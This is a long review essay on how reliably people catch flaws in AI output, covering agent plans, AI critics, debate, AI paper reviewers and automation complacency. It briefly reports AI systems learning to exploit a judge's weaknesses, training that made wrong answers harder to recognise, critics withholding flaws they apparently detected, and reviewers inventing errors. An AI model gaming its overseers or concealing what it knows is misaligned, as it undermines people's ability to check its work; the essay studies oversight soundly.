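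The rule is peculiar to this agent, and a better agent would probably have made both trades. The finding that 84% trusted the plan is therefore weak evidence about currency plans from current agents. But those people judged the plan's text, while the outcome depended on how the agent would interpret it, which users of any agent may not fully know.

### When editing made plans worse

Participants' edits improved the currency plan but made others worse. The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5. The three correct plans started at 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after participants edited them. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded for 92% of the people who could not edit its plan and 78% of those who could. Most edits were deletions. Participants deleted steps 394 times and split them 126 times.

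Across all six tasks, the four groups got correct results in 47% to 56% of cases, and the differences could be due to chance. Editing made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and correcting actions took more effort. People who edited plans were also less confident in them. This would help if they lost confidence mainly in flawed plans, but across all participants, confidence in a plan correlated only weakly with its quality (0.14).

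One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result, so they had little to lose. People might check more carefully if their own savings were involved. But He and colleagues dropped four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, which probably makes editing look slightly better than it was.

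### Plans with everything on the page

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Unlike users of a booking agent, they could see everything that would affect the result. A plan might tell the robot to pick up ball 3 in room 1 with its left gripper, move to room 2, pick up ball 4 with its right gripper, and so on for about ten steps. To check it, a person only has to keep track of the robot, the balls and the grippers. A step fails if, for example, it tells the robot to leave a room it is not in.

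Each person judged two plans from each of four sources. One source was a conventional planning program, whose plans were always correct. The other three used GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong:

| Source of the plans | Plans judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Conventional program | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 76% |
| GPT-4o with an explanation | 88% |
| GPT-4o with a revision | 69% |

Every plan from the conventional program was correct, so the 12% that people misjudged were all correct plans that they rejected. If they also rejected 12% of GPT-4o's correct plans, they must have accepted about 36% of its wrong ones to reach 76% accuracy overall. This rough estimate suggests that people miss many flaws in plans even when the page contains everything they need.

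The explanations helped people judge the plans (p = 0.02) but hardly changed how much they trusted the planner. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong. Participants read the explanation before deciding, so they mostly had to accept its answer, but they still misjudged one plan in eight. GPT-4o's explanations of its own wrong plans might be much less honest, or simply less accurate.

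In the revision condition, participants picked one of two lines and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. Half of the revised plans were still wrong. Trust in the planner ended at 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for GPT-4o without revision, while participants' judgement of the plans got slightly worse. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suspect that people who are offered a revision assume the planner has corrected itself, but confirming this would take more than 30 participants.

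### Experts reading research proposals

Research proposals are also plans, and specialists usually review them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), over 100 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) wrote research ideas and reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced them. They rated the AI's ideas more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

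Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to assume that the ideas came from existing papers and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals made with the earlier study's code, the four sample proposals that study had published, and ten papers by another system, The AI Scientist.

In 18 of the 50 documents, the experts concluded that the method matched earlier work point by point or that a large part of it came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all the documents). The 12 included two of the four sample proposals. One proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is, and every part of its method had a counterpart in a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues. The wording was different, with the paper's "weighted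 adjacency matrix" renamed a "resonance graph".

The reviewers in the 2024 study had not spotted this, probably because they were scoring novelty and not searching for a source. But the two groups of experts are hard to compare, because they were different people and had only the four samples in common. None of the 50 documents came from a human researcher, so nobody knows how much copying equally suspicious readers would find in human proposals. Some suspicions were exaggerated. In four cases, the source paper's own authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more on the five-point scale.

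The difficult part of detecting a copied proposal is finding its source. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o paraphrase 480 papers into deliberately copied proposals and tested whether AI models could detect the copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copy 89% of the time when it was given the source, and 51% of the time when it had to search for the source first. A human reviewer also has to know the earlier paper or think of the right search, because nothing in the proposal shows that it was copied.

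### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, took ideas from the 2024 study and had people try them. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from a person or from the AI system, without saying which. Each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores out of 10, before and after:

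| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Reviewers had expected the AI's ideas to work better than the human ones, but on average they didn't. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. They ended up lower than the human ideas' scores, but with 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance.

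Some of the drop in novelty scores may come from the second group of reviewers having more to read, since running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Si and colleagues found that this group considered more aspects of each idea and noticed weaknesses that the first group had overlooked.

People who worked on AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours on average, compared with 113), but reviewers rated the code equally good and the projects equally faithful to the original idea. The participants could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Researchers normally try to repair a method that doesn't work, so the experiment may overstate the harm a flawed proposal does in practice. But the same rule applied to both kinds of idea, so it does not by itself explain why the AI ideas fell further.

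### Why a plan is harder to check than an answer

A plan's success depends on settled facts, as an answer's correctness does, but also on how the world responds to the plan. The flawed plans in He and colleagues' experiment show several ways that response can make a plan fail.

A plan can rest on a false assumption. The credit card plan identified the card by its last five digits, as the user had done, but the simulated bank needed the full number and the plan had no step for looking it up. Every step looked reasonable, and a reviewer could notice the gap only by knowing what the bank's system required.

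A step that looks harmless can also do something its wording does not suggest. The first three steps of the TV repair plan were enough to book the repair, and the fourth was to send the user the reservation number. The agent had no action for sending messages, and in the run shown in the paper, it submitted the repair request a second time instead.

Finally, the plan may leave a decision open. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, and one of its steps was to ask the user to choose an itinerary. When the agent ran on its own, it usually chose one that did not fit the request and then booked hotels for it. Across all the tasks, about a third of the runs that started from a top-graded plan still ended with a wrong result, which reading the plan more carefully would not have prevented.

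Errors in a plan also add up differently. If a report makes ten separate claims and one is false, the other nine are still useful. In a plan, one failed step can ruin those that follow it, as the wrong itinerary ruined the hotel booking. Suppose that each of ten steps has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that the whole plan works is then

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

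A reviewer who judges that each step in this plan will probably work is correct, but the plan as a whole still fails four times in ten.

One remedy that He and colleagues discuss is to have the agent run the plan in a simulation, so that the user can see the results before approving it. The user could then check part of the plan more as they would check an answer. A simulation would have exposed the missing currency sale and the double booking, but it can also be wrong about the world.

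### Approving one action at a time

If some flaws appear only when the agent carries out the plan, the user could instead approve each action as the agent reaches it. For the trip to Japan, participants who could correct actions still let the wrong itinerary through in most cases, but they got the right result 23% of the time, compared with 6% for those who only watched.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this kind of supervision on 16 websites they built, each with one manipulative design, or "dark pattern", such as a ticked box that shares the visitor's data unless they notice it. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites on a person's behalf, on the other eight. Participants watched recordings of Operator and could let it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with what it was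 doing.

On average, people avoided the manipulation in 72% of cases when they worked alone and in 85% when they supervised the agent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped with 14 of the 16 designs, but their table shows that it helped with ten, made no difference with four and made results worse with two. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person could shift a result by about nine percentage points.

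Operator deserves much of the credit for the improvement. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it had avoided 11 of the 16 designs by itself. On the other five, it had stopped and asked the user to confirm. These are the shares of people who avoided the manipulation on those five:

| Design | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
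| Confusingly worded checkbox | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Account registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

On the 11 designs that Operator could handle, its supervisors avoided the manipulation 98% of the time. On the five where it needed their judgement, they avoided it 54% of the time on average, assuming that Operator behaved in the recordings as it had in the test. This is still better than the 33% they managed alone, possibly because being asked to confirm made people stop and look. But a request for confirmation is supposed to catch the cases that the agent can't settle, and users failed to avoid the manipulation in nearly half of those.

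This seems to be partly because supervisors looked only where the agent did. When asked whether they had noticed a manipulation, 66% said no after supervising, compared with 59% after working alone. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and 13 had to guess why it had done something.

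Participants often avoided a manipulation by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This counts as a success in the figures, even though the user didn't get to buy or post what they wanted. Every site was manipulative, so the experiment cannot show how often participants would have stopped the agent unnecessarily.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests may gradually stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Tang and colleagues warn that confirmations can become "blind approvals" if users don't see what the agent has checked. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure approval fatigue, since nobody judged more than eight plans or supervised more than eight tasks. They also contained far more flaws than most people would meet at work, which probably kept participants alert.

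People are likely to tire of checking an agent's requests when few of them are harmful. For illustration, suppose an agent asks for permission 50 times a day, one request in 500 is harmful, and a proper check takes 20 seconds. A harmful request would then arrive about once every ten working days, and the user would spend nearly three hours checking requests in that time. Many people would decide that checking isn't worth their time well before the first harmful request arrived.

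As with merge rates for pull requests, a high approval rate doesn't show whether this has happened. In the example, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of requests and someone who clicks without reading approves 100%. A lower rate is just as ambiguous, because users also reject harmless actions they don't want. Developers could find out by planting harmful requests early and late in a long session and counting how many the user stops.

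## Reviewers helped by an AI critic or a debate

Many reviewers in these experiments missed flaws because they never looked in the right place. Tang and colleagues' participants mostly watched what the agent clicked, and most of the programmers who left a silent defect in their code had tested nothing specific to the task. A second AI system could show people where to look. An AI critic lists suspected flaws for a person to judge. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a person. Both methods have made reviewers more accurate in some experiments, but reviewers with this help still made many mistakes.

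### A critic that lists suspected flaws

A review with a critic usually goes like this:

1. An AI model produces an answer, a document or a program.
2. A second model, or the same one with different instructions, reads it and writes comments. Each comment points to a passage and names a suspected flaw.
3. The reviewer keeps the comments that hold up, deletes the others and adds any flaws the critic missed.
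4. The reviewer gives a verdict.

The method relies on flaws often being easier to confirm than to find. If a comment on the faulty billing function had mentioned refunds, a programmer could have confirmed the defect with a single test. But the reviewer also has to recognise comments that are wrong.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test using summaries of texts of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Reviewers wrote down every flaw they could find, either alone or with up to eight comments from an AI critic. For some of the texts, other workers had written a deliberately misleading summary with a hard-to-notice flaw and recorded what the flaw was. Reviewers missed this planted flaw in 73% of cases without the critic and 55% with it.

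The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 73% of those from unaided reviewers and 71% of those from assisted ones, which suggests that assistance did not simply make reviewers more willing to complain. But assisted reviewers wrote more criticisms, and the figures imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

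McAleese and colleagues later trained a version of GPT-4 to critique code, rewarding the kinds of comments that contractors rated highly. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs, and it caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code. In one published example, it objected to the kind of check that failed in Perry and colleagues' folder task, pointing out that symbolic links and folders with similar names can get past it.

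The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. In another setup, contractors started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The resulting critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's. They were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than the critic's. Contractors also added comments less often than they kept or removed them. They therefore mostly removed false alarms and found few flaws that the critic had missed.

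McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic named a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, which led to a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some people could also have lowered a rating because of a flaw the critic invented.

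A more recent trial, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), tested AI help with court paperwork. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can grant a default judgment, but someone has to check that the request meets the legal requirements. Reviewers with an AI assistant found at least as large a share of the defects as unaided reviewers on six of seven requirements. They relied on the assistant too much at times but caught most of its mistakes. They were also more accurate than the assistant alone, whereas the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study were less accurate than the AI that helped them. The researchers in the court trial suggest looking for tasks in which people can check an answer faster than they can produce one.

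### Two models that argue for opposite answers

A reviewer who reads a critic's comment has to work out alone whether it is right, but in a debate an opponent can reply to the critic. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, partly on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject. One pair differed on whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement for three turns of at most 100 words, and chose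 again. Another group heard from a single AI adviser, which had to defend the right statement in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the rest.

| What participants received | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.028). That group started almost ten points below the one with a single adviser, so it had more room to improve. After the sessions, the two groups were nine points apart. Judging by the percentages, they had only about 92 and 80 members, so that gap could easily be due to chance. Even after a debate, more than four in ten people chose the wrong statement, compared with the five in ten expected from guessing.

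Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who had read the debates, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate in a small group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

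Earlier experiments, which Carro and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text they could not read in full. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found that this kind of debate helps weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. When no text was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly. This last result matters for reviewing because reviewers often have the whole document but lack the time or knowledge to check it.

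### When the adviser makes people worse

Debate's advantage also depends on what researchers compare it with. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the experiments that favour debate over a single adviser assign that adviser the wrong answer half the time. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

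Such an adviser can do harm. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after AI help. These are the results for those whose views matched the scientific consensus:

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |

Advisers also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right, so a reviewer's confidence would not reveal the damage.

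An ordinary chatbot can give its best answer, and a current one is right much more than half the time on many subjects. Someone who accepts every answer from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, while Carro and colleagues' human judges were right at most 65.3% of the time after the debates, even when they voted. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which extra forms of assistance gave people no overall advantage over consulting a capable model without them. The researchers knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten free consultation with a modern frontier model when people were the judges.

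Free consultation shows how accurate people will be on average, while consultation with an adviser who must defend a wrong answer shows how they do when the answer is wrong, which determines the miss rate. A debate adds an opponent in those cases, but it also adds one when the first answer was right, and that opponent may talk the reviewer out of it. Carro and colleagues saw some sign of this when AI models were the judges. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% before the debates to 79.0% afterwards, although GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%.

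### Training models to make their mistakes easier to find

Critics and debates help people check output that a model has already produced. Developers can also try to train models so that a weaker checker can tell their good answers from their bad ones. Training can have the opposite effect, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where it made wrong answers harder to recognise.

Developers can use debate as such a training method by rewarding the model that convinces the judge. Carro and colleagues cite three results. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to debate each other made judges more accurate. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge, and accuracy on maths problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found less reward hacking after debate training than after ordinary training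 on feedback from an AI model. If a judge has a consistent blind spot, debate training rewards models for exploiting it, as other preference training does.

Another obstacle is that a model may detect a flaw without being able to explain it. Saunders and colleagues had a model choose the better of two answers in two ways. In one, it only estimated whether each answer had a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each answer, and the choice depended on how serious a person judged the criticized flaw to be. When the answers were summaries, the first method picked better ones, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The models seem to have had information about the flaws that they left out of their critiques, so reviewers could not use it.

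### What AI reviewers find on their own

A critic can only help with the flaws it finds. Researchers have measured how many flaws AI critics find by planting errors in scientific papers and having AI systems review them without human help.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Some errors altered a statement, and others deleted one, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best of eleven systems, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. An AI model decided whether a comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

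*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested AI systems on 115 AI research papers, each with one planted error. The best system found 27% of the errors, and the next best found 21%. These results do not show the limit of current AI, because the best system used a small, eight-billion-parameter model and the test left out the leading commercial models. The best system sometimes recorded the error in its notes but left it out of the final review.

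The instructions given to AI reviewers also affect how many errors they find. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers and tested two older models. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers and claims. They did worse when they were also given the figures, and half of the reviews written without figures described figures the models had not seen.

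An AI reviewer given too much to read at once may miss most of the errors and invent others. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each document: a spelling mistake, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". Gemini 3.0 Pro found 3 of 6 errors in single documents and 18 of 30 in small batches, but only 4 of 144 in batches of eight documents. In the large batches, it also invented errors, including a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them. The researchers had given the model web links to the documents, which it may have failed to open. The reviews looked complete, but searching the documents for the quoted phrases would have exposed the inventions.

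The shares of errors found range very widely:

| Test | Errors planted | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak, best system | 100 | 71% |
| Fang and colleagues, best system | 115 | 27% |
| Alharbi, ordinary review | 145 | 12% |
| Alharbi, told to cross-check | 145 | 22% |
| Parekh and colleagues, single documents | 6 | 50% |
| Parekh and colleagues, batches of eight | 144 | 3% |

The tests used different errors, models and subjects, so the table doesn't rank the systems. It does show that a single detection rate for "AI reviewers" would mean little. The errors were also planted, and real ones can be harder to find. Parekh and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Son and colleagues on 83 published papers with errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of those errors, and at most 6.1% of the models' complaints pointed to them.

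A low percentage of that kind does not prove the other complaints wrong, since a paper can contain errors nobody has listed. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people checked 316 suspected mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

Someone still has to read all the comments. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 errors. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were justified. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 227 comments and caught 52 errors. People may start to skim long lists in which many comments are trivial, as they may with an agent's requests for approval.

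### Scientists who graded the reviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, did about as well as the best human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Their typical weaknesses included a poor grasp of a field's methods, losing track of long papers with many files, and exaggerating small problems.

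The comparison probably favours the AI reviewers. They were told to raise at most five points and support each with quotations, while the human reviewers had written their reports for a journal, with a median of seven points, some of them minor. The grades also cover only flaws that a reviewer raised, so they do not give a miss rate.

Of the AI reviewers' accurate criticisms, 26% were about issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer would tend to add less new information than a second person would.

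### Why a second check can add little

Like a second human reader, a critic is useful only if it finds different flaws. Suppose that a person working alone misses 40 of 100 flaws, that a critic working alone misses 30, and that the person accepts every correct comment. How many flaws get past both depends on how their misses overlap:

| Overlap | Of the person's 40 misses, the critic finds | Flaws that get past both |
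|---|---|---|
| The misses are unrelated | 28 | 12 |
| The critic misses half of what the person misses | 20 | 20 |
| The person misses everything the critic misses | 10 | 30 |

The critic finds 70% of the flaws in every row, but it cuts the person's misses by 28 in the first row and by 10 in the last. When the critic and the person tend to miss the same flaws, researchers call their errors correlated. Measuring the two separately does not reveal this correlation, so a trial has to test them together.

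In Litvak's results, the AI systems tended to miss the same errors. Each of the eleven missed between 29 and 70 of the 100 errors, and all eleven missed the same seven. If their misses had been unrelated, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would be the product of their miss rates, or about 0.00015, so we would expect almost none of the 100 errors to be missed by all of them. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, and some errors were presumably hard for every system. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, while pooling the results of different models raised the total from 71 to 91.

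Different companies' models can also share a blind spot. Zietsman (2026) planted errors in five short functions that were wrong only according to the rules of a particular trade, and ran four AI reviewers five times on each. The table shows in how many of the five runs each reviewer found the error:

| Planted error | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
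| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit of a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex, which come from different companies, found and missed exactly the same errors, so a team using both would have caught no more than a team using one. Adding Gemini would have caught the fuel error, but adding Amazon Q would not have helped. The fuel function had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude stated in all five runs that the swapped values were the official ones. This would have given a reviewer who didn't know aviation rules a second opinion supporting the mistake.

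The experiment is very small, and Zietsman chose errors that seemed likely to expose shared gaps in knowledge. In another test, Claude found all five textbook programming mistakes in every run, even though it had also written the code. A critic with the same training as the author can therefore still find the author's mistakes. It is most likely to miss those that come from missing knowledge, because a model that has not learned a rule can neither follow it nor notice violations.

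Planted errors may also be a poor guide to how well a model checks its own work, because a person who alters a sentence or a line of code may create a mistake that the model would never have made and can easily detect. The mistakes left in the model's own work are more likely to be ones it would judge correct.

Zietsman proposes writing the rule as an automatic test, separate from the code. Such tests caught all the planted errors, though Zietsman wrote them knowing what the errors were. A written rule can also help an AI reviewer. In the first attempt at one experiment, the function descriptions accidentally stated the trade rules, so Claude only had to compare the code with its description. Zietsman had to remove the rules to test what Claude knew by itself. Both approaches require someone to know that the rule exists.

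## What the experiments have in common and where they differ

Miss rates in the main experiments with human reviewers ranged from at most 14% to 87%. The table lists them roughly from lowest to highest. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Experiment | Reviewers and material | Time | Flaws | Prevalence | Miss rate | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | Freelancers, clauses of summaries | 41 seconds per clause | Planted | 50% | At most 14% | – |
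| Huang and colleagues | Published researchers, claims in AI reports | About 20 hours per report, with later rounds | Planted | 84% | 28% to 47% | High |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 students, Python programs | 10 minutes | Natural | – | 30%, or 48% after training with a reward | – |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | 35 teachers, writers, students and others, answers about a long text | 3 minutes | Natural | About 50% | 41% to 47%, or 65% to 70% after training with a reward | – |
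| He, Gu and colleagues | 2 finance students, financial documents | – | Planted | Every document | 39% to 56%, by type of error | – |
| Basili and Selby | 74 students and professionals, short programs | 2.75 hours (professionals) | Both | Every program | 50% | Professionals thought they had found 75% |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers, one-line assertions | About 5 minutes each | Natural | 50% | 51% | About 4 out of 5, right or wrong |
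| Braz and colleagues | 146 people, mostly developers, 140 lines of Java | – | Planted | Every program | 35% or 79%, by flaw | – |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, Python functions | 6 to 11 minutes | Planted | 67%, half of them silent | 61% of silent defects | 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of misses |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 doctors in dermatology, answers to exam-style questions | – | Natural | 12.5% | 66% | – |
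| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors, drafted replies | – | Planted | 22% | 67% | 75% called the drafts safe |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, mammogram ratings | – | Planted | 30% | 55% to 80%, by experience | – |
| Saunders and colleagues | Paid workers, summaries | – | Planted | – | 73%, or 55% with an AI critic | – |
| He and colleagues | 248 people online, everyday plans | – | Natural, chosen by the researchers | 50% | 87% | – |

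The order of the rows means little, because the researchers counted different things as misses. Dissanayake and colleagues counted as misses four tasks in which the programmer recognised the defect but could not fix it. Without those, the miss rate is 55%. For the dermatology doctors and the radiologists, a miss is a wrong final answer when the AI was wrong, including answers they would have got wrong without the AI. The dermatology doctors started out right in 48 of these decisions and gave up the right answer in 17 of them, or 35%. The 87% in the last row is the share of flawed plans that people said they trusted, which is not quite the same as approving them.

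Most of the experiments also give no false alarm rate, so nobody can tell whether their reviewers were poor at spotting flaws or just inclined to accept. In some, such as Basili and Selby's, every item contained a flaw, so reviewers had no sound output to wrongly reject.

Comparisons within one experiment are safer, but even there the miss rate depends heavily on the flaw. The rate varied nearly as much across Dissanayake and colleagues' six silent defects as across the whole table. An experiment with four or six planted flaws therefore gives better evidence about those flaws than about reviewers in general.

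### Time and expertise

People who found a flaw had often spent longer on the task. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, this link remained after adjusting for the round, task order and differences between people. But in Basili and Selby's experiment and in Wen and colleagues' programming task, people spent more time on the programs in which they missed more flaws. None of the experiments in the table randomly assigned reviewers different amounts of time to find the same flaws, so they can't show how much extra time would help.

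Expertise helped in several cases but did little in others. Advanced programmers fixed more than three times as many silent defects as beginners, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But Basili and Selby's professionals did no better than one of the two student groups, and published researchers still missed at least 28% of the planted errors in reports on their own field. Both sets of results make sense if what matters is knowing about the particular flaw, as Braz and colleagues' experiment with two security flaws also suggests.

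### Warnings and visible failures

A visible failure is the most effective signal in these experiments, at least for the output that fails. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants readily dealt with code that failed the automatic checks, but any effect on the next piece of code seems to have been short-lived. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it" and made them verify more.

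A general warning, which prompts people to look harder without showing them where, has a weaker effect. Braz and colleagues' warning mostly helped people who had overlooked the more familiar flaw. Huang and colleagues' experts knew that some claims were hidden tests, and Perry and colleagues' participants knew that their tasks concerned security, but both groups still made many mistakes.

### Less effort when the AI is reliable

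Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. The concern is much older than language models. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), as Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the experience they need when the machine fails. One of the 12 interviewed users described how their own checking changed: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

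Not checking can be a reasonable choice. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a reviewer who can accept the AI's recommendation or make the effort to check it, and who checks only if the risk of an error outweighs the effort. In a simplified version, suppose the effort of checking offsets a fifth of the value of a correct decision. A reviewer whose AI is wrong 25% of the time will check, and one whose AI is wrong 15% of the time won't. If a check always reveals the truth, as the model assumes, the first reviewer gets every decision right and the second only 85%.

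Real checks are worse than that. If a check catches only a share $d$ of the wrong recommendations and never spoils a right one, the reviewer with the weaker AI does better only if

$$0.75 + 0.25\,d > 0.85, \quad\text{that is, } d > 0.4$$

If the miss rate is above 60%, as in several rows of the table, the more accurate AI would give better results even if nobody checked it.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each spent about an hour judging 44 job applications. They had to pick out applicants whose mathematical ability, as measured by their scores in an international skills survey, was above a threshold. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no help or help from an algorithm that was right 75% of the time, 85% of the time or always. They knew how accurate their algorithm was, practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, and could earn a bonus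 of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent more time on each application than those with the 85% one and followed the advice less often. They were also more accurate, but the difference was significant only on a 10-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, not on right-or-wrong decisions alone. Both groups did better than recruiters without an algorithm, and those with the perfect algorithm did best. The weaker algorithm's advantage came mostly from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to overrule the advice.

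Dell'Acqua's experiment is good evidence that people try less when they know their AI is better, and weaker evidence that their decisions get worse as a result. Their effort fell even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy. But Dell'Acqua did not vary the bonus, and none of the experiments in the table varied what reviewers earned for finding the same flaws. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts, and their reviewers still missed many wrong answers, but the experiment had no flat-pay group for comparison, so this doesn't show that the extra pay made no difference.

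### Why people may miss rare flaws more often

As AI gets better, flaws also become rarer, and people may miss a larger share of them for that reason alone. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in visual search experiments, in which people look for an object in a picture. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people performed very badly when the objects were rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers also show the effect.

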